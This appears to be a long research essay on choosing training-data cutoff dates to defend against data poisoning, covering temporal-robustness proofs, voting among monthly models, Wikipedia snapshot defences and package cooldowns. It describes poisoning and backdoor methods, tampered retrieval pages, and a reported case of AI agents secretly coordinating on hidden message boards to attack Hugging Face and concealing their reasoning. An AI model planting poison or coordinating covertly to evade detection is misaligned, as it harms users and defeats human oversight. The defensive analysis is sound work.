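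Developers can recover some of this loss without newer web pages. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the 2022 answers to questions that it already got right some of the time. Its score on other questions, marked against their 2022 answers, rose by up to 62% in relative terms. The model had evidently learned many of the newer answers but tended to give older ones. A developer with a 2022 cutoff could use the same method to help a model use more of what it learned from 2020 and 2021 data.

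### Software that has moved on

Most software relies on programming libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. Library maintainers regularly deprecate functions, meaning they advise programmers to stop using them and often plan to remove them.

All the models tested in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) had trouble with deprecated functions when completing code. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an earlier measurement across eight Python libraries, in which 25% to 38% of the models' uses of functions involved deprecated ones. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) gives a figure of 37.4% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Models also struggle when a task requires a particular version of a library. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites a test of 116 such problems, on which GPT-4o succeeded 39.9% of the time even with ten attempts at each. These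 are old models, and current ones may do considerably better.

A later cutoff would fix only part of this, because missing data isn't the only cause. Programmers eventually replace only 22% of the deprecated functions in their code, according to a study cited in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, so newly crawled code still contains a lot of old usage. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) similarly says that training data mixes old and current usage and that the model learns both. Still, according to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, earlier researchers identified the age of the training data as the main cause, and a model can't learn a replacement that didn't exist before its cutoff.

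*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) provides some evidence from a large, fairly recent model, Gemini 3 Pro, which it tested on repairing crashes in the Linux kernel. The model's rate of successful repairs was 6.85% higher for crashes from before its knowledge cutoff of January 2025 than for later ones. The share of repairs that were almost the same as the developers' own was 22.73% higher. Since the second gap is so much larger, the model had probably memorised some published repairs. If so, the result overstates how much its general understanding of the kernel had aged.

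An early cutoff can create a security problem. Suppose somebody discovers a serious flaw in 2024 in a library version released in 2021. A model with a 2022 cutoff has learned from plenty of code that uses that version but from none of the warnings about it. The cutoff keeps out tutorials poisoned later, but the model may still recommend the vulnerable version, even though nobody tampered with it.

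### Letting the model look things up

The loss may be manageable, partly because a model can search the web or read supplied documents while it answers (retrieval). Retrieval should work well for an isolated fact, such as the winner of an election, because one good page contains the whole answer.

For code, retrieval closes only part of the gap. *When LLMs Lag Behind* reports that retrieval improved success by up to 13.5% on Rust functions absent from the models' training data. It also notes that a model given the correct documentation may still follow what it learned earlier. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a test of whether models can write code for particular library versions, found that smaller models benefit less from retrieval. Among its ten most common libraries, retrieval helped the full-size GPT-4.1 on seven, GPT-4.1 mini on five and GPT-4.1 nano on three.

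Retrieval also moves the risk of tampering from training to use. If a user asks the model how to install some software and the model searches the web, it may find an altered installation page that the cutoff kept out of training and repeat that page's malicious instruction.

The two risks differ in ways that partly favour retrieval:

| | Tampering in training data | Tampering in retrieved pages |
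|---|---|---|
| Documents needed | Hundreds for a simple backdoor, and far more for a complex one | One may be enough |
| Who is affected | Anyone whose input contains the trigger | Users whose questions lead to the page |
| Can the operator see the cause? | Rarely, because the model doesn't record what it learned from | Yes, if the system logs the pages it reads |
| Repair | Further training, or a new model | Block the page |

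A developer can reduce the second risk by limiting retrieval to a few trusted sources, such as the official documentation of major libraries. This excludes much of the open web, but it may keep the part that matters most for a coding model.

### Machine-written text in newer crawls

The other reason to discount the loss is that newer crawls may be less useful, because language models wrote more of them. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues argue in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that developers may come to need text collected before generative AI spread in 2022. They compare this text to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which manufacturers of sensitive instruments seek out because it contains less radioactivity.

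Burden and colleagues worry about model collapse, a gradual loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. They use hats as an example. If 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue ones, a random sample of 20 people will contain no red hats about 82% of the time (0.99^20). A model trained on such a sample writes only about blue hats. If its writing halves the share of red hats in online text to 0.5%, the next sample of 20 will contain none about 90% of the time. After enough rounds, red hats disappear from the data.

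The mechanism is sound, but how well it describes web crawls is less clear. The effect is strongest when each model's output replaces the earlier text. A developer who adds new crawls to old ones still has the original mentions of red hats, although they make up a smaller share. Training sets also contain trillions of words, so a feature found in 1% of the text will not be missed by chance. Only much rarer features, such as minor dialects or obscure facts, would be at risk.

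How much of the web is now machine-written is hard to measure, because no detection method is foolproof. As a rough substitute, Hugging Face counted phrases that ChatGPT tends to use, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency was about constant until a crawl from the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. The count, which stops in 2024, shows the direction of change but not the share, since people use these phrases too and much machine-written text doesn't contain them.

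So far, measurements don't show that the machine-written text in recent crawls harms models. The crawls with the most phrases typical of ChatGPT were among the best in Hugging Face's comparison, and the team thought machine-written text might have helped. Yan and colleagues' best average scores also came from 2023 and 2024 data. However, all these models were small, and the tests measure common knowledge, so a model could lose rare facts and unusual styles without its score falling. Hugging Face cautioned that the result might not hold for much larger training runs. Results from crawls up to 2024 are also weak evidence about crawls from 2026, which very likely contain more machine-written text.

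Developers who want older text already have a large public supply. Li and colleagues gathered 29 trillion tokens from Common Crawl releases between May 2013 and July 2024. Each release contributed 100 to 500 billion tokens, and most date from before 2022. Wikipedia's edit history covers the same years. Some of the richest collections are private. Burden and colleagues point to companies that stored emails, messages and other user content before 2022, and propose that a trusted body hold such data and charge developers for access. Data sold as "pre-2022" would need the same proof of age as any other archive.

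Avoiding machine-written text is a modest reason to choose an early cutoff, but not a reason to go back very far. Based on Hugging Face's phrase count, a cutoff at the end of 2022 would exclude nearly all text from ChatGPT, and moving it back to 2020 would gain almost nothing more.

### Models that need an early date

Some research requires a model trained without recent data. A test of whether a model could have predicted share prices in 2018 is misleading if the model was trained on text about 2018. Yan and colleagues had their models rate about 61,000 company news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good or bad for the share price. With models whose data ended before the year of each headline, a typical increase in the rating was associated with a next-day return 0.28 percentage points higher. With the 2024 model, which was trained on text from the whole period, the return was 0.33 points higher.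 The apparent improvement would be useless to an investor, who would not have had the later text.

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), a test of look-ahead bias in finance, lists commercial date-limited models with more than 500 billion parameters, so strict cutoff dates are compatible with large-scale training. But the models' sizes don't show how much ability they lost by leaving out recent data.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares models with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930. The largest, Talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters. The paper measures how many bits each model needs to encode a byte of text, where fewer bits mean a better fit. The 1913 model needed 30% more bits per byte for text from after its cutoff than for text from before it, and Talkie-1930 needed 41% more.

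At these dates, the main obstacle is how little text survives in digital form. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project to train models on Polish from before 1918, notes that an existing corpus for 1830 to 1918 has about a million words. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that would support a model of roughly 100,000 parameters. The project assembled 3.1 billion words, which by the same rule is enough for only a few hundred million parameters. A developer with a 2022 cutoff has thousands of times more text, so this isn't a problem in English, though it could be in languages with little text online.

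A period model still has an advantage that is hard to reproduce in a modern one, because it has no later knowledge that needs to be suppressed. In *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, Talkie-1930 was the best at judging which text was likely for its period. It also scored about 32 for authenticity with human judges, compared with about 27 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and about 24 for Kimi K3, two large modern models. But the modern models scored above 94 on historical knowledge, while Talkie scored 23 or less. A historian who wants to know about 1930 should probably ask a modern model, and use the period model to study how people wrote and what they took for granted.

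### What each kind of model loses

Suppose a developer in December 2026 is choosing between cutoffs of 1 January 2022 and 1 January 2025, which differ by three years of data. Yan and colleagues' results suggest that the earlier cutoff would lose about 2 points on general tests, the difference between their 2021 and 2024 models. Longpre and colleagues' average suggests a further loss of about 1.2 points on dated tasks (three years at 0.41 points each), and probably somewhat more for news. Both figures come from small models, so they are only a starting point for a developer's own measurements. The historical research model in the table is for studying the years before 2022.

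| Effect of the earlier cutoff | General assistant | Coding model | Historical research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts from 2022 to 2024 | Serious, but search can supply many of them, with the exposure that brings | Serious for new tools and security warnings, minor otherwise | No loss; later facts would spoil the research |
| Changed language | Minor, at roughly 1.2 points on dated tasks | Minor | A gain, because the model fits the period better |
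| Outdated libraries | Matters only when users ask for code | The largest loss, especially for fast-changing libraries such as PyTorch; slight for NumPy | No loss |
| Lower general ability | About 2 points on easy tests; better filtering may make up for it | Perhaps similar, but the tests didn't include programming | About 2 points, which most researchers could accept |
| Less machine-written text | A possible benefit, so far unproven | A possible benefit, so far unproven | A clear benefit, because the aim is to study what people wrote |

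## Choosing the cutoff date

A developer can train and test models to measure how much an earlier cutoff hurts performance, but the benefit depends on when attackers started, which outsiders rarely know. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) offers a way to reason about the benefit without knowing that date. It measures attacks in time, because no attacker can go back and start earlier. Most earlier work measured how many poisoned samples a model can tolerate. An attacker on the open web can always post more, so a defence that relies on a maximum number may not last long.

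### Earliness and duration

They divide time into periods, such as months. Each training sample has an input x, a label y and a date t, the period in which it became available for collection. The attacker may insert any number of samples and remove any number of genuine ones. Let t_end be the last period of data collection, and let t_first and t_last be the earliest and latest dates among the samples that the attacker inserted or removed. Then:

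earliness = t_end − t_first + 1

duration = t_last − t_first + 1

An attack's earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is how long it lasted. If collection ends in December 2026 and someone plants text from July to September, the attack has an earliness of six months and a duration of three.

The definitions are useful only if the attacker cannot directly set the dates of samples. An attacker can still choose when to post, or block somebody's upload and submit it again later, but neither makes new poison look old. Wang and Feizi suggest several dates that could meet this condition, including the publication date of an online article. A publication date works for a news site whose editors control it, but data from the open web needs capture dates, backed by whatever proof of age the archive can offer.

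The guarantee behind a cutoff then has a short proof. Suppose a learner discards every sample from the last T periods and trains on the rest, and an attack has an earliness of at most T.

1. By definition, t_end − t_first + 1 ≤ T, so t_first ≥ t_end − T + 1.
2. Every sample that the attacker inserted or removed therefore has a date later than t_end − T.
3. The learner discards all samples with such dates, so the remaining training set is the same as it would have been without the attack.
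4. The same training procedure on the same data gives the same model.

If a developer collects data until the end of December 2026 and sets a cutoff of 1 January 2022, T is 60 months, and no attack that began in those 60 months can affect the model through the web data. This holds however many documents the attacker planted.

A developer can also lose this protection by accident, because the proof requires the learner to ignore the discarded periods completely. If 2025 is discarded, for example, a quality filter trained on 2025 pages still lets that year's data influence the model slightly. The guarantee doesn't cover an attack that began one month before the cutoff, even if nearly all of its poison came later.

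### Voting among models from different months

Wang and Feizi's own defence, temporal aggregation, keeps the recent data. The developer trains a separate model on each month's data and uses the majority answer from the latest models, for example the latest 24. An attack lasting six months can corrupt at most six of those 24.

To check whether an answer is safe, the developer sets aside the six votes an attacker might control and counts the other 18. In the worst case, all six go to the runner-up.

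| Untouched votes | After the attacker adds six | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13 against 5 | 13 against 11 | The answer stands |
| 12 against 6 | 12 against 12 | A tie, which a fixed rule has to settle |
| 11 against 7 | 11 against 13 | The attacker can change the answer |

If the attack started within the last six months, the exposed models are the latest six. If the developer assumes only that the attack lasted no more than six months, it could have happened at any time, so the answer has to pass the same check for every run of six consecutive models. An attack can expose more models when each is trained on several months of data, because the training periods overlap. With three months of data per model, a six-month attack can reach eight models (6 + 3 − 1).

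Voting can therefore protect against a short attack that happened before the cutoff date. A 2022 cutoff wouldn't exclude data from a short campaign in early 2021, but that campaign would corrupt only a few of the monthly models. The developer can also work out from the votes alone how long an attack would have to last to change a particular answer.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on about 192,000 headlines that the news site HuffPost published from February 2012 to December 2017. Models had to predict which of 41 sections each headline came from. Starting about halfway through the period, they were tested on each month's headlines after training only on earlier months. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time. Voting among 24 monthly models lost little accuracy. For a sizable share of the headlines, it also guaranteed that the answer couldn't be changed by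 attacks that started as much as 8 to 11 months before data collection ended, or that lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. That is close to the method's limit, because an attacker who controls 12 of the 24 models can force a tie even if all 24 would otherwise agree.

The team also measured how the accuracy of a single model changed as they added older headlines to its training data.

| Section | Latest month only | Latest 6 months | Latest 12 months |
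|---|---|---|---|
| All sections | 54.09% | 53.47% | 53.15% |
| World news | 59.00% | 36.79% | 25.56% |
| Politics | 62.13% | 55.36% | 53.96% |
| Travel | 52.30% | 59.46% | 62.26% |
| College | 42.30% | 51.68% | 57.28% |

The average hardly changes because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. Older headlines more than halved the accuracy for world news but raised it by ten points for travel, where having more examples helped more than their age hurt. Some of the drop in world news may come from changes to the site's sections, since most were active in only some of the months. Even so, an average over all subjects can badly misrepresent a cutoff's effect on any one subject.

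Voting is hard to apply to large language models. HuffPost has a fixed list of sections, so two models can easily give the same answer, but two chatbots can both answer correctly without sharing a sentence, so there is no obvious way to count their votes. Wang and Feizi's proofs also require that training on the same data always produces the same model, which developers can't easily ensure when they train across thousands of chips.

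The other obstacle is computing time. In the HuffPost experiment, the monthly models shared a language model, RoBERTa, which turned each headline into 768 numbers, and differed only in a small final layer. With large language models, each of the 24 monthly models would need a complete training run. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) gives a figure of about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, for one run of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Twenty-four such runs would take about 480,000 hours, and the developer would then have to run all 24 models to answer each question. Each model would also have only one month of web data to learn from.

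Sharing a base model would save most of that money but leave the base model unprotected. The guarantee covers only the headlines, so if somebody had poisoned the text used to pretrain RoBERTa, all 24 votes could have been wrong together.

In web crawls, unlike in the HuffPost data, a poisoned page that stays online can be captured repeatedly, each time with a new date. An attacker who works for one week and leaves the page up for a year may then affect twelve monthly models. Voting probably suits smaller jobs better, such as training a classifier that filters web pages by quality before they are used as training data.

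### Deciding whether to admit another month

Most developers will therefore train one model and have to pick one point at which its web data stops. A simple rule is to admit another month of data if

value of the month > added chance of undetected poisoning × harm

The added chance is how much including this month raises the probability that poison gets into the model and nobody notices before release. Value and harm have to be in the same units, such as dollars or a score the developer devises.

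The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a month of data is worth 2 units and an undetected backdoor would do 500 units of harm.

| Added chance of undetected poisoning | Expected harm | Value of the month | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 | 2 | Admit |
| 0.4 percentage points | 2 | 2 | No difference |
| 1 percentage point | 5 | 2 | Leave out |

The decision depends almost entirely on the chance, which is the number the developer knows least about. Tests on dated material can give a rough value for a month of data, and if the value of 2 were twice or half the true value, the first and last decisions in the table would stay the same. But a tenfold error in the chance reverses the decision. An error that large is realistic, because developers' filters differ at least tenfold in how much poison they let through, and nobody knows how many people are planting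 it.

If the developer thinks 0.1 and 1 percentage points are equally likely, the average is 0.55 points and the expected harm is 2.75, so the month should be left out. It would be worth admitting only if the developer put the probability of 1 point below one third.

The harm may be easier to estimate and to reduce. A model that runs commands on customers' computers can do far more damage than one that only sorts support tickets. If the harm were 50 units instead of 500, the expected harm would be only 0.5 even at the higher chance, and the extra month of data would be worth including. A company could therefore reasonably use a 2022 cutoff for one product and a 2025 cutoff for another.

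Applying the rule one month at a time can mislead because the months aren't independent. A few hundred documents may be enough to plant a simple backdoor, so most of the added risk comes from the month when a campaign passes that number, though that month may look no different from the one before. Value also varies by month, since one might include the release of a library that is now widely used. A developer who wants that month's data under a single cutoff must also accept the data from every earlier month. It is safer to compare candidate cutoff dates, such as January 2022 and January 2025, by their total value and total expected harm.

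The added chance is probably higher for recent months. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group about poisoning AI data started in January and had 46,000 followers by August 2026. Following a group is much easier than planting a working backdoor, and the article's main example is a false answer from a search engine's AI summary, which may have had nothing to do with training. Still, far more people know about data poisoning than in 2021.

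### Reasons for particular dates

When nobody can estimate the chance of tampering well, it can be sensible to choose a date tied to a notable event. An event that changed what attackers could do, or wanted to do, is evidence about when the risk rose. But the candidate dates protect against different things.

| Reason for the date | Cutoff | What it keeps out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Nearly all chatbot-written text | Most of that text isn't poison |
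| Before a published attack | Early 2023, for domain takeovers and timed Wikipedia edits | Attackers who learned the method from the publication | Others may have found it earlier |
| Before a source changed hands | Different for each source | Whatever the new owner added | Outsiders can miss the change |
| Before the first known swarm of AI agents | End of April 2026 | Records of AI misbehaviour | Earlier cases may come to light |

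There is good evidence that AI-written text spread across the web after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in over a third of the pages that had appeared since the release, based on a July 2026 snapshot. The company Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language URLs from Common Crawl. It classed 35.9% of new articles as mainly AI-generated within a year of the release and 48% within two years, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The share has stayed around half since early 2025.

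Both studies sorted pages by publication date, which owners can falsify. Pew Research Center acknowledges that only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl have such a date in their code, and that those pages aren't a random sample. The overall pattern is probably still right, since the two studies used different methods and both found a large share.

The ChatGPT date is only a rough security cutoff. Chatbots made it easy to write thousands of plausible pages, and their popularity gave people a reason to try to influence them. But the known tools for poisoning web data appeared in 2025, so a developer who is worried about those tools but not about machine-written text could admit two more years of data.

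A cutoff date set before an attack was published may still be too late. Criminals, for example, were buying lapsed domains long before Carlini and colleagues published their study. Publication also alerts defenders, some of whom added hashes in this case, so later data is not always riskier than earlier data.

A developer has the strongest reason to choose a particular cutoff date when control of a source changes. If the domain of a software installation page got a new owner in March 2024, the developer can use the last capture from before March and drop the later ones. This loses very little data because it affects only one site. However, changes of control can be hard to detect. Registration records often show when a lapsed domain was re-registered, but they may not show that a company sold its website privately or that a volunteer handed over the password to a project's documentation.

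### The proposal for a global cutoff of April 2026

The most recent candidate date comes from a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. *We need a global training cutoff of April 2026* calls for all AI developers to exclude later data in order to keep true accounts of AI misbehaviour away from future models, rather than to stop poisoning.

The post responds to an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was running. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board, and roughly 700 eventually joined the attack.

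The post gives three reasons for keeping material about the attack out of training data. A model that reads how people discovered the attack and reacted to it could learn to avoid detection. It could also learn which methods of coordination worked and try them itself. And investigators have published translations of some of the agents' internal reasoning, which could show a model why it might want to hide its own. The post sets the cutoff in April because the earliest published case of agents coordinating undetected was from May, and it proposes moving the date back if anyone finds an earlier case.

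Commenters replied that the main cause was reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of fine-tuning. The agents had worked out how to coordinate without reading about any such attack, so removing accounts of it would not stop other agents from doing the same. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) also suspects that the timing was key, because the attack happened while OpenAI was training a new model. Another reply was that developers are very unlikely to give up reinforcement learning, so they should at least not give it specific examples of how to misbehave.

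If the commenters are right, a trusted snapshot cutoff does little to address the main cause, because the reward for cheating is the same no matter what year the web data ends.

Some evidence suggests that training on text about AI can affect how a model behaves. Tice and colleagues trained four models on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only how much of the text was about AI. They then asked each model to choose, in a range of situations, between an aligned action, which its developers would want, and a misaligned one, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning. The researchers had written synthetic documents to match the first set of questions but not the second.

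| Training data | First set of questions | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% stories and articles about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% stories and articles about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI helped, which supports the idea behind the proposal. But the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including science fiction and safety research. An April 2026 cutoff would remove only what people wrote after that date, so nearly all of the flagged data would remain. Adding millions of documents about misbehaving AI raised the first figure by only six points and left the second unchanged. After fine-tuning, the model trained on those added documents chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text.

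Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it doesn't require giving up recent data. One commenter on the LessWrong post similarly suggested training on invented scenarios in which agents discover others misbehaving and report it.

These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a capable agent might learn more from real accounts of a successful attack than from invented stories. The LessWrong post proposes that AI companies test this by training models with and without the news of the attack and comparing how often they misbehave or coordinate. Training a model like those of Tice and colleagues takes about 20,000 chip-hours, so a small version of the test would be affordable, and its result would be a much better reason for a cutoff than the present argument.

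The cutoff date is also uncertain. A second group of agents, also apparently OpenAI's, used a dormant German wiki as a message board. Willison dates their first posts there to 24 May, which fits an April cutoff. But Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, much of it unconfirmed. If any of that activity turned out to be from February, the proposal's rule would move the cutoff to January, and models already trained on data up to April would violate the new cutoff.

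An April cutoff is earlier than necessary for most of the risks the proposal covers, though. OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack on 19 July, so web pages from May and June can't contain news of the attack or public reactions to it. The only related material they could contain is what the agents left behind, such as the posts on the German wiki.

This matters because some developers have already trained on data from after the proposed date. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the end of the training data for a model released on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same month for all four of the company's latest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, which matches the proposal. The page gives no reason for the date, and the cutoff is unlikely to be a response to the attack because the model came out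 too soon after the attack became public.

Other companies would need to do more before anyone could tell whether they complied. Jozefiak, in *How stale is your AI?*, listed 20 models from eight developers in September 2026 and found published cutoffs for only ten, ranging from August 2024 to June 2026.

### One date for everything or a date for each source

A single cutoff date for all sources is easy to state and check, and it also stops excluded text from getting in through copies elsewhere. If a developer uses a 2022 cutoff for a suspicious news site and a 2026 cutoff for Wikipedia, an article that the site published in 2024 can still get in through a Wikipedia page that quotes it. A 2022 cutoff for every source would keep that text out wherever it appears.

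A single cutoff date suits some sources better than others, because they differ greatly in both risk and value. A developer loses little by using only old mathematics pages but a lot by using only old PyTorch documentation. The reason for choosing a date can also apply to some sources more than others. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in about one in ten .com pages in 2026, 4.6% of .org pages and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages. A developer who picks a 2022 cutoff to avoid machine-written text therefore has little reason to apply it to government websites.

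The decision rule shows what setting separate dates can achieve. In the earlier example, the rule excluded a month of data worth 2 units because it added 1 percentage point of risk, for an expected harm of 5 units. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that most of the value comes from the official documentation of major libraries and most of the risk from everything else.

| Part of the month's data | Value | Added chance | Expected harm | Decision |
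|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 1.2 | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 | Admit |
| Everything else | 0.8 | 0.9 percentage points | 4.5 | Leave out |

Splitting the month turns a rejection into a gain of 0.7 units. However, developers may make exceptions for the sources they most want, and an attacker who wants to reach a coding model will target those sources. Once attackers know that a developer accepts documentation up to 2026 and everything else only up to 2022, those starting now can target only the documentation. The documentation's added chance may then be well above 0.1 points.

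A reasonable compromise is one early date for the whole web, with a short written list of exceptions. Sources with a known publisher and a clear benefit would get a later date, and sites that changed hands would get an earlier one. If the list grows to thousands of sites, it will be hard to say what the cutoff protects against.

### Attackers who plan ahead

One objection to any cutoff is that a patient attacker can plant content before it. *Poisoned Pretraining* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack, in which the attacker spreads small, harmless-looking pieces of text across many obscure websites and waits for crawlers to collect them.

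An attacker needs to keep the page online only until a crawler visits, and can then let the domain lapse while the archive keeps the copy for years. Waiting therefore takes little money or effort, so a cutoff doesn't make an attacker who has already planted something give up.

An old cutoff protects much better against elaborate, profitable attacks than against simple sabotage, because the attacker has to plan years ahead. To poison a model that a developer trains in 2026 on data from 2021, somebody had to decide to do it in 2021, before chatbots had hundreds of millions of users. They also had to choose a goal that would still be useful five years later. A trigger that produces gibberish doesn't go out of date, but a backdoor that makes an agent download a program needs a server that the attacker still controls in 2026. And nobody in 2021 could have planted bad advice about a library that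 didn't exist yet.

This advantage depends on the date staying fixed. If a developer always sets the cutoff twelve months before training begins, text planted in January 2027 is too new for a model trained that summer but eligible for one trained in the summer of 2028. A moving cutoff only delays such text, whereas a fixed cutoff of January 2022 excludes it permanently. But with a fixed cutoff, the training data becomes more outdated every year, so few developers of general assistants are likely to keep the same date for long.

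Announcing a cutoff date in advance makes tampering easier, as it does with Wikipedia dumps. If a developer says in January 2027 that its next model will use everything captured before 1 July, attackers have nearly six months to get their text online, and Common Crawl's regular releases help them predict which crawl will be the last one included. The proposed April 2026 cutoff avoids this problem because nobody who read the proposal in September could still add anything to an April crawl.

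Keeping a future cutoff date secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can use an automated program to plant text every month without knowing which month matters. But sometimes a developer has to promise a date in advance, for example in a contract that guarantees customers reasonably current knowledge. The promise could then cover only a few sources that the customers need, such as the documentation of the software they use. For the rest of the web, the developer could keep a cutoff from before the contract was public, so that anyone who learned of the deadline from the contract would be too late to plant text before the cutoff.

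## Admitting newer data after a delay and extra checks

A fixed cutoff rejects every page captured after it, including the great majority that nobody has tampered with. A developer who needs some of that newer material can capture it now, keep the copies out of training for a fixed time called a holding period, correct or discard any that turn out to be bad, and then train on what remains.

A holding period works only if someone is looking for tampering. If someone plants a page in March and nobody examines it, the page is just as harmful when a six-month hold ends in September. A fixed cutoff, by contrast, keeps out later poisoned data whether or not anyone finds it. The checks during a hold also have to be thorough. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to examine Python software, describes a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI, the main public registry of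 Python packages, from March 2021 until someone discovered it in November 2024. Even a three-year hold would have let the package through, and people had downloaded it 37,100 times by the time it was discovered.

### Two defences for Wikipedia

Wikipedia suits a holding period well because its editors already look for vandalism and usually undo it quickly. Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences against frontrunning. Under either one, a bad edit can reach the training data only if it survives longer than editors usually take to find it.

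One is to copy the articles in random order. If the snapshot takes 24 hours and the attacker can't tell when it will reach a given article, the edit may have to last all day. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a typical bad edit covers only about a tenth of the period in which the copy could happen:

share of articles protected = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

Random order cuts the attack success rate from roughly 32% to about 10%. The 32% is the share of reversions that took more than an hour, and it serves as the baseline because an attacker could predict the copying time to within about an hour. The same study estimated that 6.5% of attacks would succeed with no defence, but that figure is a less fair comparison because it assumes the worst timing for the attacker.

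The true protection is probably a little below 90%. In the same data, about a tenth of reversions took more than a day. Those alone account for at least 2.4 hours of the average, so the real average is probably more than 2.5 hours. The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to restore the edit. Wikimedia's new exports give every article roughly the same deadline, so Wikimedia would have to vary the hour at which it copies the articles instead of their order.

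The other defence is a true holding period. Wikimedia would take a snapshot, hold it for a day or more, apply any corrections that editors made in the meantime, and then publish it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors undo in time from 50% to 90%, so the share that survives would fall fivefold, from 50% to 10%. These percentages exclude vandalism that nobody ever reverted, so the share of all malicious edits that survive must be higher than 10%.

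If the held snapshot accepted every later edit, an attacker could wait for the freeze and then submit the poison as a "correction" or delete an accurate passage. Carlini and colleagues would therefore accept changes only from trusted moderators. This smaller group would catch fewer bad edits in the same time than the 90% figure suggests, because that figure includes reversions by anyone.

Both defences are weakest on articles that few people watch and in languages with few moderators. Neither helps much against an attacker who makes a series of small changes that look valid to a human reader.

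A developer could apply a version of the second defence without Wikimedia's help. Wikipedia's full edit history includes reversions, so a developer can take each article as it stood on 1 January, check its history up to 1 February, and drop any version that a trusted editor has since reverted. A month is far longer than most reversions take, and a month-old copy of an encyclopedia is nearly as useful as a current one.

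### How long software teams wait

Software developers have started using holding periods too, and they have much better records of how quickly people discover attacks. Most programs depend on packages from public registries such as PyPI and its JavaScript counterpart, npm, and automatic tools fetch new versions soon after they appear. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can publish a malicious version that reaches thousands of projects before anyone inspects it. A holding period, or cooldown, makes these tools ignore any version younger than a set age.

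The usual wait is a few days. *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists settings from two hours, for extensions to Microsoft's code editor, to 21 days, for security company Snyk's automatic upgrades. The JavaScript installer pnpm waits one day by default (mcollina, *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*). GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has waited three days by default since July 2026 (GitHub, 2026, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*). Before that, users had to set a wait themselves. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that 64.3% of the configurations with a general delay used seven days.

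The case for such short waits is that people catch the best-known attacks very quickly. daniakash's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* lists how long each of 21 widely reported incidents lasted. The table shows six of them.

| Incident | Time before discovery or removal | Would a seven-day wait have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| reviewdog/action-setup (2025) | About 2 hours | Yes |
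| Axios (2026) | About 4 hours | Yes |
| PyTorch torchtriton (2022) | About 5 days | Yes |
| event-stream (2018) | About 2 months | No |
| Polyfill.io (2024) | About 4 months | No |
| XZ Utils (2024) | Over 2 years | No |

Across the whole list, a seven-day wait would have stopped 11 incidents, shortened two and made no difference to eight. daniakash says this isn't a controlled study, and several of the eight never involved a package registry. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites what appears to be the same list to support its three-day wait, and warns that a cooldown does little against a backdoor that stays dormant.

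Popular packages get unusual attention. When attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a package that people install 15 to 20 million times a week, the first report came after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI's administrators had quarantined it after about two and a half hours, according to PyPI (2026). PyPI (2025) says it handled 92% of the malware reports it received in 2025 within 24 hours, but that time is measured from the report, which may come long after the upload. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that malicious packages from 2015 to 2019 had been available for 209 days on average before anyone publicly reported them, with a median of 67 days. At least half of those packages would still have been unreported after a seven-day wait, though detection has surely improved since then.

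A holding period can fail if it starts from the wrong date. Nesbitt points out that for one type of software, the package tool Dependabot counts from the day a programmer saved the code instead of the day the project released it. A version written 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day wait. For web pages, the equivalent mistake would be to count from the publication date instead of the capture date.

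### Why planted text can outlast the wait

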